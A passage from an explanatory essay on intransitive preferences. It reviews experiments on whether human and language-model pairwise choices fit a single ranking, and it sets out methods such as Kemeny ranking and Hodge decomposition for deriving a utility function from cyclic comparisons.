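At the 5% level, chance alone could produce about four violations in the first row and two in the second. None of the people with ventromedial damage had a significant violation. But in separate questions that everyone answered only once, 9.9% of that group's sets of three choices were cycles, compared with 5.7% for healthy participants. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences less stable without making them non-transitive.

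This is good evidence that ordinary choices between sure outcomes rarely involve strong cycles, but weaker evidence about the cases philosophers discuss. Yu and colleagues chose artworks and chocolate bars of similar value, and someone who picks each option in a pair about half the time easily passes the test, because her three probabilities add up to about 1.5. They also did not arrange the options, as Tversky did with the applicants, so that small differences would add up to a large one.

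Regenwetter and other colleagues have also studied moral preferences. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* compared three models of the choices of 28 people. One treats the choices as noisy reflections of a single ranking, another adds a strict limit on the noise, and the last is a random utility model in which the ranking itself can vary. Everyone's choices were consistent with the first and last models, but the model with the strict limit did badly. Overall, the data favoured the random utility model. So people can be quite inconsistent in their moral judgements without having preferences that run in a circle. But when choices of any kind fit a mixture of rankings, that doesn't rule out a mixture of cycles.

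*Dataset from an experiment on transitivity* (Guadalupe-Lanas, Artola-Jarrín and Cruz-Cárdenas, 2025) covers choices between consumer goods, which are also sure outcomes. The 70 participants were surveyed in Ecuador, some from the central bank and others from the Catholic University. They chose in three situations: without restrictions, with a budget and changing prices, and after a fall in income. Anyone looking for cycles in these data should compare answers within a single situation, because the money a person has left is part of the outcome.

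### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used a mathematical puzzle similar to Temkin's three dice to design 11 sets of three options. In their most successful set, the options were:

- X: a two-thirds chance of £15 and a one-third chance of £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: a one-third chance of £27 and a two-thirds chance of £5

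The most common pattern was to prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. In the first round, 59% of participants gave cyclic answers, and 60% did when they answered the same questions again. About a quarter gave the same cycle both times. In the other ten sets, between 4% and 35% of answers were cyclic in each round.

If Jim's adviser drew a new ranking at random for every question, her answers to the three questions would form Jim's cycle 8 times in 27 and the opposite cycle once in 27, so they would be cyclic a third of the time. No other mixture of rankings produces more cycles when each question gets an independent draw, which is why 60% is so high.

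The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that changing rankings combined with errors could still explain such results. To test this, Birnbaum (2021) presented choices of the same design 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. His model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a session, so if she answers the same question differently in one session, at least one answer is an error. He could then estimate how often each person made errors and whether her choices were cyclic apart from those errors. Most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but 7 of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of non-transitive preferences at least some of the time.

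Tversky's original task also still produces majority cycles. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe a review of six replications in which many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

However, all these results bear only indirectly on sure outcomes. People may choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay more, and that rule can produce a cycle among lotteries even if their ranking of the possible payments is transitive. Conversely, someone who ranks gambles consistently may still have a cycle among jobs or pains, which differ from one another in ways that gambles don't.

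### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) argue that the triangle inequalities can also make transitive preferences look non-transitive. Suppose someone always ranks A above B and B above C, but sometimes picks the wrong option by mistake. She makes mistakes 5% of the time when choosing between A and B or between B and C, but 25% of the time when choosing between A and C. So she chooses A over B with probability 95%, B over C with probability 95%, and C over A with probability 25%. These add up to 2.15, so no mixture of rankings fits her choices, even though her preferences never change. Bob's adviser might have the same problem.

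Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference. The researchers therefore assume that each choice between x and y depends on a strength of preference that varies from moment to moment. The person chooses x if it is positive and y if it is negative, and she answers faster the further it is from zero. Her underlying preference is the average strength, because the noise averages out to zero.

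Their test counts her as preferring x to y if, at every time limit, she has already chosen x at least as often as y. For example, she must have chosen x at least as often within one second, within two seconds, and so on. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An answer within a given time means that the strength of preference was at least a certain distance from zero.
2. So if quick choices of x are always at least as common as equally quick choices of y, strong preferences for x are at least as common as equally strong preferences for y.
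3. The average strength therefore cannot favour y.

If the test shows that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, with at least one strict preference, then her underlying preferences are non-transitive. Under the test's assumptions, a mixture of rankings can't produce this result. If the strength of each preference is the difference between two momentary scores, then the average strength is the difference between the average scores, and average scores always form a ranking.

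Jim's adviser would not fail this test. Suppose she values the nearest place at 2, the next at 1 and the furthest at 0. On two days she prefers A to B by 1, but on the third she prefers B to A by 2, so her quickest choices between them are for B, even though she chooses A more often. The same happens with the other two pairs, so the test does not reveal a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their method to two existing sets of data on lotteries. As a rough first check, they counted cycles in which people made every choice faster than their own median time:

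| Data | Possible cycles per person | Average majority cycles | Of these, share with only fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015 | 95 | 19.5 | 54% |
| Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010 | 306 | 47.2 | 90% |

If noise caused most of these cycles, they should usually include at least one slow, difficult choice. Using the full test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the cycles reflect non-transitive preferences. In a typical cycle, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize. The professor's choices between contracts follow the same pattern.

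Their conclusion still depends on what response times measure. A person might answer quickly because one prize is easy to read, not because she strongly prefers it. The noise must also average out to zero. If a display regularly makes C look better than it is when C appears next to A, the method will count this mistake as part of her preference.

### What would settle the disagreement

Regenwetter and colleagues see little evidence of non-transitive preferences, because mixtures of rankings fit almost all the choice data they examined. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think the response times show that many people do have such preferences. The two sets of results need not conflict. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each has a sum of only 1.8, so she passes the first test easily. But if she makes each of these choices more often than its reverse within every time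 limit, the second test reveals a cycle. The disagreement is then about whether response times reliably indicate the strength of her preferences.

To settle this for sure outcomes, researchers could give people options like Tversky's applicants, repeat each pair at least 20 times, record response times and apply both tests to the same answers. They could also ask about all three pairs within a few minutes, and repeat this over many sessions. If a person's ranking changes only between sessions, her answers within each session should fit one ranking, apart from occasional errors. Jim, for example, would have understood his adviser sooner if he had asked her all three questions on the same Monday. If a person instead has a stable cycle, it should appear repeatedly within single sessions, more often than her error rate would explain. Birnbaum's experiment is close to this design, but uses lotteries.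 Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say that they are indifferent, because forced choices between options they rank equally can form a cycle.

Such an experiment should also vary how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found violations of transitivity using the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. But across three experiments, people's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to combine each option's features into an overall judgement.

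## Whether language models' choices fit one ranking

A language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, is in some ways easier to test for cycles than a person. Researchers can ask it about every pair of outcomes thousands of times, in separate sessions, so that no answer depends on an earlier one. Two papers from 2026 find that a single ranking fits models' choices very well, while two others find violations that one ranking doesn't easily explain. In all four, a model "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it tends to choose it.

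### From forced choices to scores

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fits a utility function to a language model's choices. The researchers describe two outcomes, and the model has to pick one. After many such choices, they fit one score to each outcome so that the model tended to pick the higher-scoring outcome in each pair.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven models. The outcomes covered four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies), with between 136 and 168 outcomes in each. Examples include saving 60 giant pandas from dying and expanding a tax credit for children. They presented each pair they used in both orders, set aside 5% of all pairs for testing, and fitted the scores with a random utility model.

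The scores predicted the models' choices on the pairs set aside with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and no model fell below 88.9% in any domain. Accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%, and lowest for policies, at 92.1%. Accuracy may have been lower for policies because the other three domains included numbers. Within a single religion, species or country, the fitted scores almost always rose with the number saved, so many of those comparisons were probably easy.

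### Preferences as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these scores predict the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

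Excluding ties, the texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. A larger gap between the two scores did not reliably change this result. But the judges could detect better work, because texts written with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time. Promising a harmful outcome made the texts worse than promising nothing.

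These results show that a model can consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. This doesn't mean the ranking is wrong, since a utility function only has to represent the comparisons it came from. Other behaviour may follow the ranking more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did tasks.

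### Choices between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested transitivity more directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven models, they could read the internal scores for the answers "A" and "B" instead of counting repeated choices.

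Within one prompt, these scores always form a ranking, because they are numbers. But portfolio A might get a different score when the alternative is C instead of B, so cycles can still arise across prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore took sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse, and checked whether its choice between the first and third agreed. Making that choice at random would score 0.5 on average. Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, although the paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

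These options are lotteries rather than sure outcomes, and each has only two features, both numerical. A simple formula that increases with return and decreases with risk explained most of the variation in the scores of the open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Jobs, pains and moral wrongs may be harder to compare consistently.

The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable than their order. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk. This should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but for Gemma 4 31B the average change was equivalent to multiplying or dividing those odds by about 15. Many models also strongly favoured one label when both portfolios were identical. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and combined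 the results, so their transitivity scores apply to the combined choices.

### Violations of strong stochastic transitivity

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the prompt and with the items in both orders.

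Their test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, the last figure is 20 percentage points short of the required 80%. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate how often each item wins on average, put the items in that order, and find the average shortfall across all sets of three.
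2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger difference never makes winning less likely.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulations predicted in nearly all cases, even when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt's wording and the order of the options fixed. But the excess varied greatly. It was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, and only 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

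Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Violations can also occur without a cycle. Someone with a fixed ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity by making more mistakes on one pair than on others, as in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example. A violation is therefore evidence against a single ranking with the same kind of noise in every comparison, but it can be consistent with a single ranking whose noise varies between pairs.

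### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices may come from a mixture of rankings, like those of Jim's adviser. In their statistical model, each answer comes either from one of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores or from a coin toss. They estimated the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. Asterisks mark estimates that the computation did not reach reliably.

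| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, so the estimates near five are the least certain.

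A model's choices can fit several rankings without the model having several sets of values. One of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities by population, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. City populations have a correct order, so at least one of these rankings is wrong. On the car dilemmas, though, different rankings could reflect different moral views. When Chawla and colleagues fitted rankings to human answers to the same dilemmas, the ranking with the most weight favored children and pregnant women, and one with less weight favored doctors and executives. The data combined many people's answers, however, so they do not show that any one person had both rankings.

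A mixture of rankings doesn't explain all the violations either. One ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of the tasks, but all three sets of choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations predicted. Something else, such as mistakes that are more common for some pairs than others, must explain these violations.

### The order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The six groups of seven situations ranged from more to less severe. Each pair within a group appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model.

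Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that each model assigned to starting its reply with "1" or "2", rather than sampling answers. They then checked whether there was a single ranking for which the model chose the higher-ranked option in every comparison at least 50% of the time, and then at least 90%. They also checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce exactly those probabilities.

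| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Some mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Random answers would almost never form a ranking of seven items, so 36 out of 60 is far above chance. But many of these rankings depended on which situation came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. Grok's fourth group is an extreme case:

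| Place, from worst | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Running over a squirrel on purpose | Cancelling a blind date on sight |
| 2nd | Eating pizza off a dead body | Ignoring a curfew |
| 3rd | Telling a girlfriend to change religion | Sponsoring a rival team's bake sale |
| 4th | Cheating at cards | Cheating at cards |
| 5th | Ignoring a curfew | Telling a girlfriend to change religion |
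| 6th | Cancelling a blind date on sight | Running over a squirrel on purpose |
| 7th | Sponsoring a rival team's bake sale | Eating pizza off a dead body |

Both columns are transitive, but they can't both show how wrong Grok's choices imply these acts are. Sensitivity to the order in which options are presented can even produce a ranking when a model has no preferences. Suppose a researcher arranges every pair so that the situation that comes earlier on a fixed list is option 1. A model that always answered "1" would produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and swapping the options in every pair would reverse it. A test of transitivity would not detect the problem unless the researcher compared the results from both orders.

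### What averaging does

Averaging a model's choices over both orders removes this kind of bias if being listed first always adds the same amount to an option's score. Buchanan and Foster rely on this reasoning. Averaging over different situations is harder to justify, because running over a squirrel and hitting a student with a ruler are different outcomes, even though both violate physical care.

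When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last. But for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. (The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but in its detailed results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches both orders of its fourth group.) Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, though none of its 12 individual sets did.

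Averaging a model's choices over the two orders in which the options are presented can make them fit a mixture of rankings, because opposite choices cancel out. If a model chooses A over B 95% of the time in one order and 5% in the other, the average is 50%, and choices near 50% easily fit a mixture. If the choices in each order already fit a mixture, their average does too, because combining two mixtures of rankings gives another mixture.

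For a single ranking, averaging can have either effect. Wasson and colleagues give this example of two rankings that combine into a cycle:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | x, y, z |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | y, z, x |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | x over y, y over z, z over x |

Something similar may have happened to Llama. Four of its 12 sets fitted a single ranking, and the other eight each had at most five groups of three principles that violated transitivity. After averaging, 11 groups violated it.

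### How accurate scores can hide cycles

Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% accuracy is compatible with many cycles. Suppose there are 150 outcomes in 50 groups of three. Every outcome in a higher group beats every outcome in a lower one, but the three outcomes within each group form a cycle. A ranking can get all but one pair in each group right, which makes it correct for 99.6% of the 11,175 pairs, even though every outcome belongs to a cycle and no utility function represents the choices.

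Accuracy also measures only whether the scores predict which option the model chooses more often, not how often the model chooses it. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, the ranking A, B, C predicts all three majority choices, so a check of accuracy would find no errors. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose A over C at least 90% of the time, so Chawla and colleagues' test would count this as a large violation.

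A single ranking's average accuracy also depends on which outcomes are compared. Most models will choose to save 60 people rather than one cockroach, and including many such pairs raises the average without testing the close comparisons where cycles are likely. A high score means that a single ranking summarizes the choices well, which may be enough for predicting them, but the exceptions could still be systematic rather than random mistakes.

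### Why the two papers disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict choices better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets fitted any mixture. These findings are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

Wasson and colleagues' test is also very strict for a model whose choices are nearly certain, so a model can fail it without having cyclic preferences. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. The relevant sum is 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.01 = 2.008, just over the limit of 2, although the choices follow a single ranking almost perfectly. With human choices, researchers would attribute such a small excess to chance, but Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so there is no sampling error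 to allow for. In GPT-5.2's fourth group, every choice followed the same ranking at least 90% of the time in both orders, but only one of the two sets fitted a mixture.

The experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | Five widely used models, none of them the same |
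| Items | 50 in each task | Seven in each set |
| Prompts | Four wordings and both orders, pooled to fit the mixtures | One wording, with each order tested separately |
| Choices | Sampled answers | Probabilities of the first piece of the answer |
| Reasoning before answering | Yes, for some models | Switched off |

Pooling the prompts could explain part of the difference. Some of Chawla and colleagues' prompts told the model that it was a professional comedian, and others did not. If a model ranked jokes differently when told it was a comedian, the pooled answers would look like a mixture of rankings, even if the model had a single ranking for each prompt. Chawla and colleagues showed that violations of strong stochastic transitivity remain when the prompt is fixed, but not that a mixture explains them. Fitting the mixture separately to each prompt and order, or applying Wasson and colleagues'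 test to the same answers, would be a better test.

### Models that reason before answering

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Wasson and colleagues switched this off because they could not read the probabilities they needed after a model had reasoned. They note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

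Chawla and colleagues included models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B, and recorded their final answers. These models also violated strong stochastic transitivity. The results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because these models also differ from the others in size and training, and the study did not test the same model with reasoning on and off.

Reasoning could make a model's choices more consistent, for instance by leading it to apply the same standard to every pair, but it could also make them less consistent, because the model may raise different considerations each time it reasons about the same pair. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same pairs with reasoning on and off, keeping the wording fixed and testing each order of the options separately. They could then check whether the model's written reasons match the rankings estimated by a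 mixture model. If answers that appeal to protecting children follow one ranking and answers that appeal to obeying the law follow another, that would be much stronger evidence for a mixture than a better statistical fit.

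## Building a utility function from inconsistent comparisons

When comparisons form a cycle, anyone who needs a utility function to predict choices or to give an artificial agent a goal has to overrule some of them. Different methods overrule different comparisons.

### Why sorting fails

The obvious way to get a ranking from pairwise comparisons is to sort the outcomes. Insertion sort, a common method, takes the outcomes one at a time, compares each with the lowest one ranked so far, and moves it up until it loses a comparison. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

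| Order of entry | Questions asked | Resulting ranking | Preference overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A or B? B or C? | A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | B or C? C or A? | B, C, A | A over B |
| C, A, B | C or A? A or B? | C, A, B | B over C |

Each time, the user asks two questions and assumes the answer to the third. The ranking depends on the order of the questions, and the user gets no warning that anything went wrong. If the agent keeps the winner of each comparison, the last outcome to enter wins, as with Fred's lunch.

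*Hamiltonian paths in tournaments* (Bang-Jensen, 2006) treats sorting as a special case of finding a path that visits every outcome once, where each outcome beats the next. There is only one such path if the preferences are transitive, but there are three in the cycle. A sorted list can therefore put every pair of neighbours in the right order and still be wrong about outcomes further apart. *Searching for Sorted Sequences of Kings in Tournaments* (Shen, Sheng and Wu, 2003) studies a stricter kind of list, in which each outcome also beats every later one, either directly or by beating something that beats it. All three rankings in the table also pass this test.

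Comparing every outcome with a single baseline doesn't help. Suppose the agent prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. The table shows how strongly the agent prefers each outcome to the baseline.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +1 | C, A, B |
| B | +3 | 0 | −2 | A, B, C |
| C | −1 | +2 | 0 | B, C, A |

Researchers have met this problem when using one language model to judge the answers of others. Chawla and colleagues report that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the judges had non-transitive preferences, so the ranking depended on the choice of baseline.

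Scores can also depend on the order of comparisons. The Elo system, used in chess, adjusts two players' ratings after each match. If three players start with equal ratings and beat each other in a cycle, the winner of the last match ends up with the highest rating. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) compared the two methods on votes between language models' answers. In sets of three models where the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order 77% of the time, and Elo 68%.

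### Reversing the fewest comparisons

A more principled repair is to choose the ranking that disagrees with as few comparisons as possible. When the comparisons come from voters, this is called the Kemeny ranking. The comparisons it disagrees with form what computer scientists call a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle.

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the blogger niplav finds this approach intuitively appealing because a person who wants to become consistent would want to give up as few of her judgements as possible. The approach also preserves some of the larger structure of her preferences. niplav proves that if she prefers everything in one group to everything in another, the repaired ranking always keeps the first group above the second.

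The method works best when cycles come from slips. Suppose someone has a true ranking, and each of her answers independently matches it 90% of the time. Each extra disagreement between a proposed ranking and her answers makes those answers nine times less likely, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the most likely to have produced them. *Noisy Sorting* (2017) points out that finding the most likely ranking under this kind of noise is a feedback arc set problem. But the professor choosing between contracts doesn't make slips, because he applies his $500 rule correctly every time. He can use the method to find how few judgements he needs to give up, but not which of them is mistaken.

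The answer is often not unique either. Reversing any one preference breaks a cycle of three, so three rankings tie. With 150 outcomes in 50 separate cycles of three, ranked one above another, about 7 × 10^23 rankings tie. Taking the strength of preferences into account can break such ties. In the cycle with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, C over A is the weakest preference, and reversing it leaves the ranking A, B, C.

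Counting reversals without their strengths also gives a near-tie the same weight as a firm preference. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* raises this problem for measures of inconsistency. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a simple count records the same violation whether the judge picks A over C 49% of the time or never. The paper therefore adds a measure of how far the judge's choices depart from transitivity.

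Another drawback is that the method may reverse a preference the agent is sure of. niplav gives an example with four outcomes in which every repair with the fewest changes reverses the same preference. This happens, for instance, if an agent prefers D to C, C to both A and B, and both A and B to D, and hasn't compared A with B. Both of her cycles include the preference for D over C. Reversing it breaks both cycles, while any other repair takes at least two reversals. So the method reverses this preference, even if it is the one she is most certain of.

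Finding the best ranking can also take too long. Twenty outcomes have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, and the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt one exists. A simple shortcut is to rank outcomes by how many comparisons each one wins. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that this never reverses more than five times as many comparisons as the best ranking does.

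### Fitting scores by least squares

Instead of reversing comparisons, we can look for scores whose differences match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this by minimising the sum of the squared errors. If the agent has compared every pair once, each outcome's score is simply its average lead over all the outcomes, counting 0 for itself:

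- A scores (0 + 3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3.
- B scores (−3 + 0 + 2) / 3 = −1/3.
- C scores (1 − 2 + 0) / 3 = −1/3.

Each score is the average of a column in the baseline table, so no single baseline determines the result. The next table compares the scores with the original preferences.

| Preference | Original strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
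| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The scores reverse the preference for C over A and make B and C tie, although the agent preferred B by 2. The remainder is a pure cycle in which each outcome beats the next by 2. Splitting preferences into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part is called a Hodge decomposition. The squared preferences in the two parts add up to the original total of 14, of which 12, or 86%, is cyclic.

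Jiang and colleagues treat the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The scores summarise the comparisons well if it is small, but if it is large, they think there may be no reasonable overall ranking. They also stress that cycles need not come from errors.

Exchange rates show why strengths have to add up. If an apple trades for two bananas and a banana for three carrots, an apple should trade for six carrots. If it trades for only five, a trader can exchange five carrots for an apple, the apple for two bananas, and the bananas for six carrots. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the goods can have consistent prices only if no such profit is possible. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the condition becomes that the strengths around any three outcomes sum to zero. In the agent's cycle, they sum to 6.

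If an agent has compared every pair of outcomes, checking every set of three will find any inconsistency, but if some comparisons are missing, it may not. Aird imagines a car buyer, Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, but has never compared A with C or B with D. No scores fit her preferences, but checking sets of three won't reveal this because she hasn't compared every pair in any of them. Jiang and colleagues' method separates cycles like this from cycles of three. The difference matters because cycles of three may affect only similar outcomes. For example, food lovers might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still agree that everything in the second group is better than everything in the first.

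Least squares gives a single set of scores, up to a constant added to all of them, and a computer can find it quickly. But it requires a measure of how strong each preference is. If every preference is given a strength of 1, all three outcomes in a cycle get a score of 0. The method then replaces all three of the agent's preferences with indifference, rather than reversing any of them.

Using the strengths can also change a ranking that was already transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, A to C by 1, and B to C by 10. She ranks them A, B, C, but the scores are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, which puts B first. About a third of the total is "cyclic", although her preferences contain no cycle. A large leftover part therefore shows that the strengths don't add up (here, 1 + 10 is not 1), but the preferences may still be transitive.

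Minimising the absolute errors instead of their squares makes the scores less sensitive to one extreme answer. In the cycle with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, however, very different sets of scores tie for the smallest total error. Making all three outcomes equal gives a total error of 6, and so does putting A above B by 3 and B above C by 2.

### Scoring features

Both repairs score only the outcomes that the agent has compared. To score new ones, we need to know which features matter to her. Aird suggests placing Alice's cars on a map by weight and sportiness, then drawing an arrow for each comparison, pointing to the car she prefers. One could then estimate which direction she would want to move from any point on the map, remove the circular part, and find a single utility function that covers every possible car. Aird had not yet put this into practice, and many different estimates of those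 directions would fit four comparisons.

A simpler approach is to value each feature separately and add up the values. Suppose each step in academic rank is worth the same amount to the professor. The table adds the value of each contract's rank to its salary.

| Value of one step in rank | A (full professor, $5,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | C (assistant, $6,000) | Ranking | Judgements lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
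| $400 | $5,800 | $5,900 | $6,000 | C, B, A | A over B, B over C |
| $500 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | All tied | All three |
| $600 | $6,200 | $6,100 | $6,000 | A, B, C | C over A |

Any value above $500 gives the ranking A, B, C, and any value below it gives C, B, A, so he must always give up at least one of his original judgements. This is true even if the two steps have different values. For A to beat B and B to beat C, each step must be worth more than $500, so the two together are worth more than $1,000 and A beats C.

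The professor can't work out what rank is worth from his answers, because they conflict on that question. He has to think about it directly. If he decides that a step is worth $400, he gives up two judgements, even though giving up one would have made him consistent. This is a good reason not to choose a repair just because it changes the least.

Adding up values also avoids a problem that majority voting can have with only two outcomes. Nurmi describes a voter who compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each.

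| Criterion | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiation skills | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | ? |

X wins on three of the five criteria, but Y wins on all three issues. Nurmi concludes that the voter may have no preference between them. If she gives each of the 15 comparisons one point, Y wins 9 to 6, whether she adds the points by criterion or by issue. But if the criteria matter equally and she only cares whether X or Y is ahead on each, she has no reason to count points this way.

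Scoring outcomes separately guarantees a ranking but doesn't make it accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a language model's judgements are transitive if it scores each text separately and we compare the average scores, but can be non-transitive if it compares the texts directly. When the researchers had models reason step by step first, the direct comparisons became more accurate but less transitive.

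### Asking about lotteries

To combine several criteria, an agent needs to know how large the differences are on each one. Its preferences between lotteries can reveal this, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the approach back to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

Take the three universities that formed a cycle under majority rule. On publications alone, A is best and C is worst. We can ask what chance of getting A's publication record rather than C's would be as good as having B's for certain. If the answer is 80%, B scores 0.8 on publications. The table gives a full set of invented answers.

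| University | Publications | Teaching | External impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The totals rank the universities B, C, A. This reverses the majority ranking of A over B because A is only slightly ahead on publications and impact, while B is far ahead on teaching. Using these totals assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally on every criterion. If it doesn't, the agent also needs to weight the criteria.

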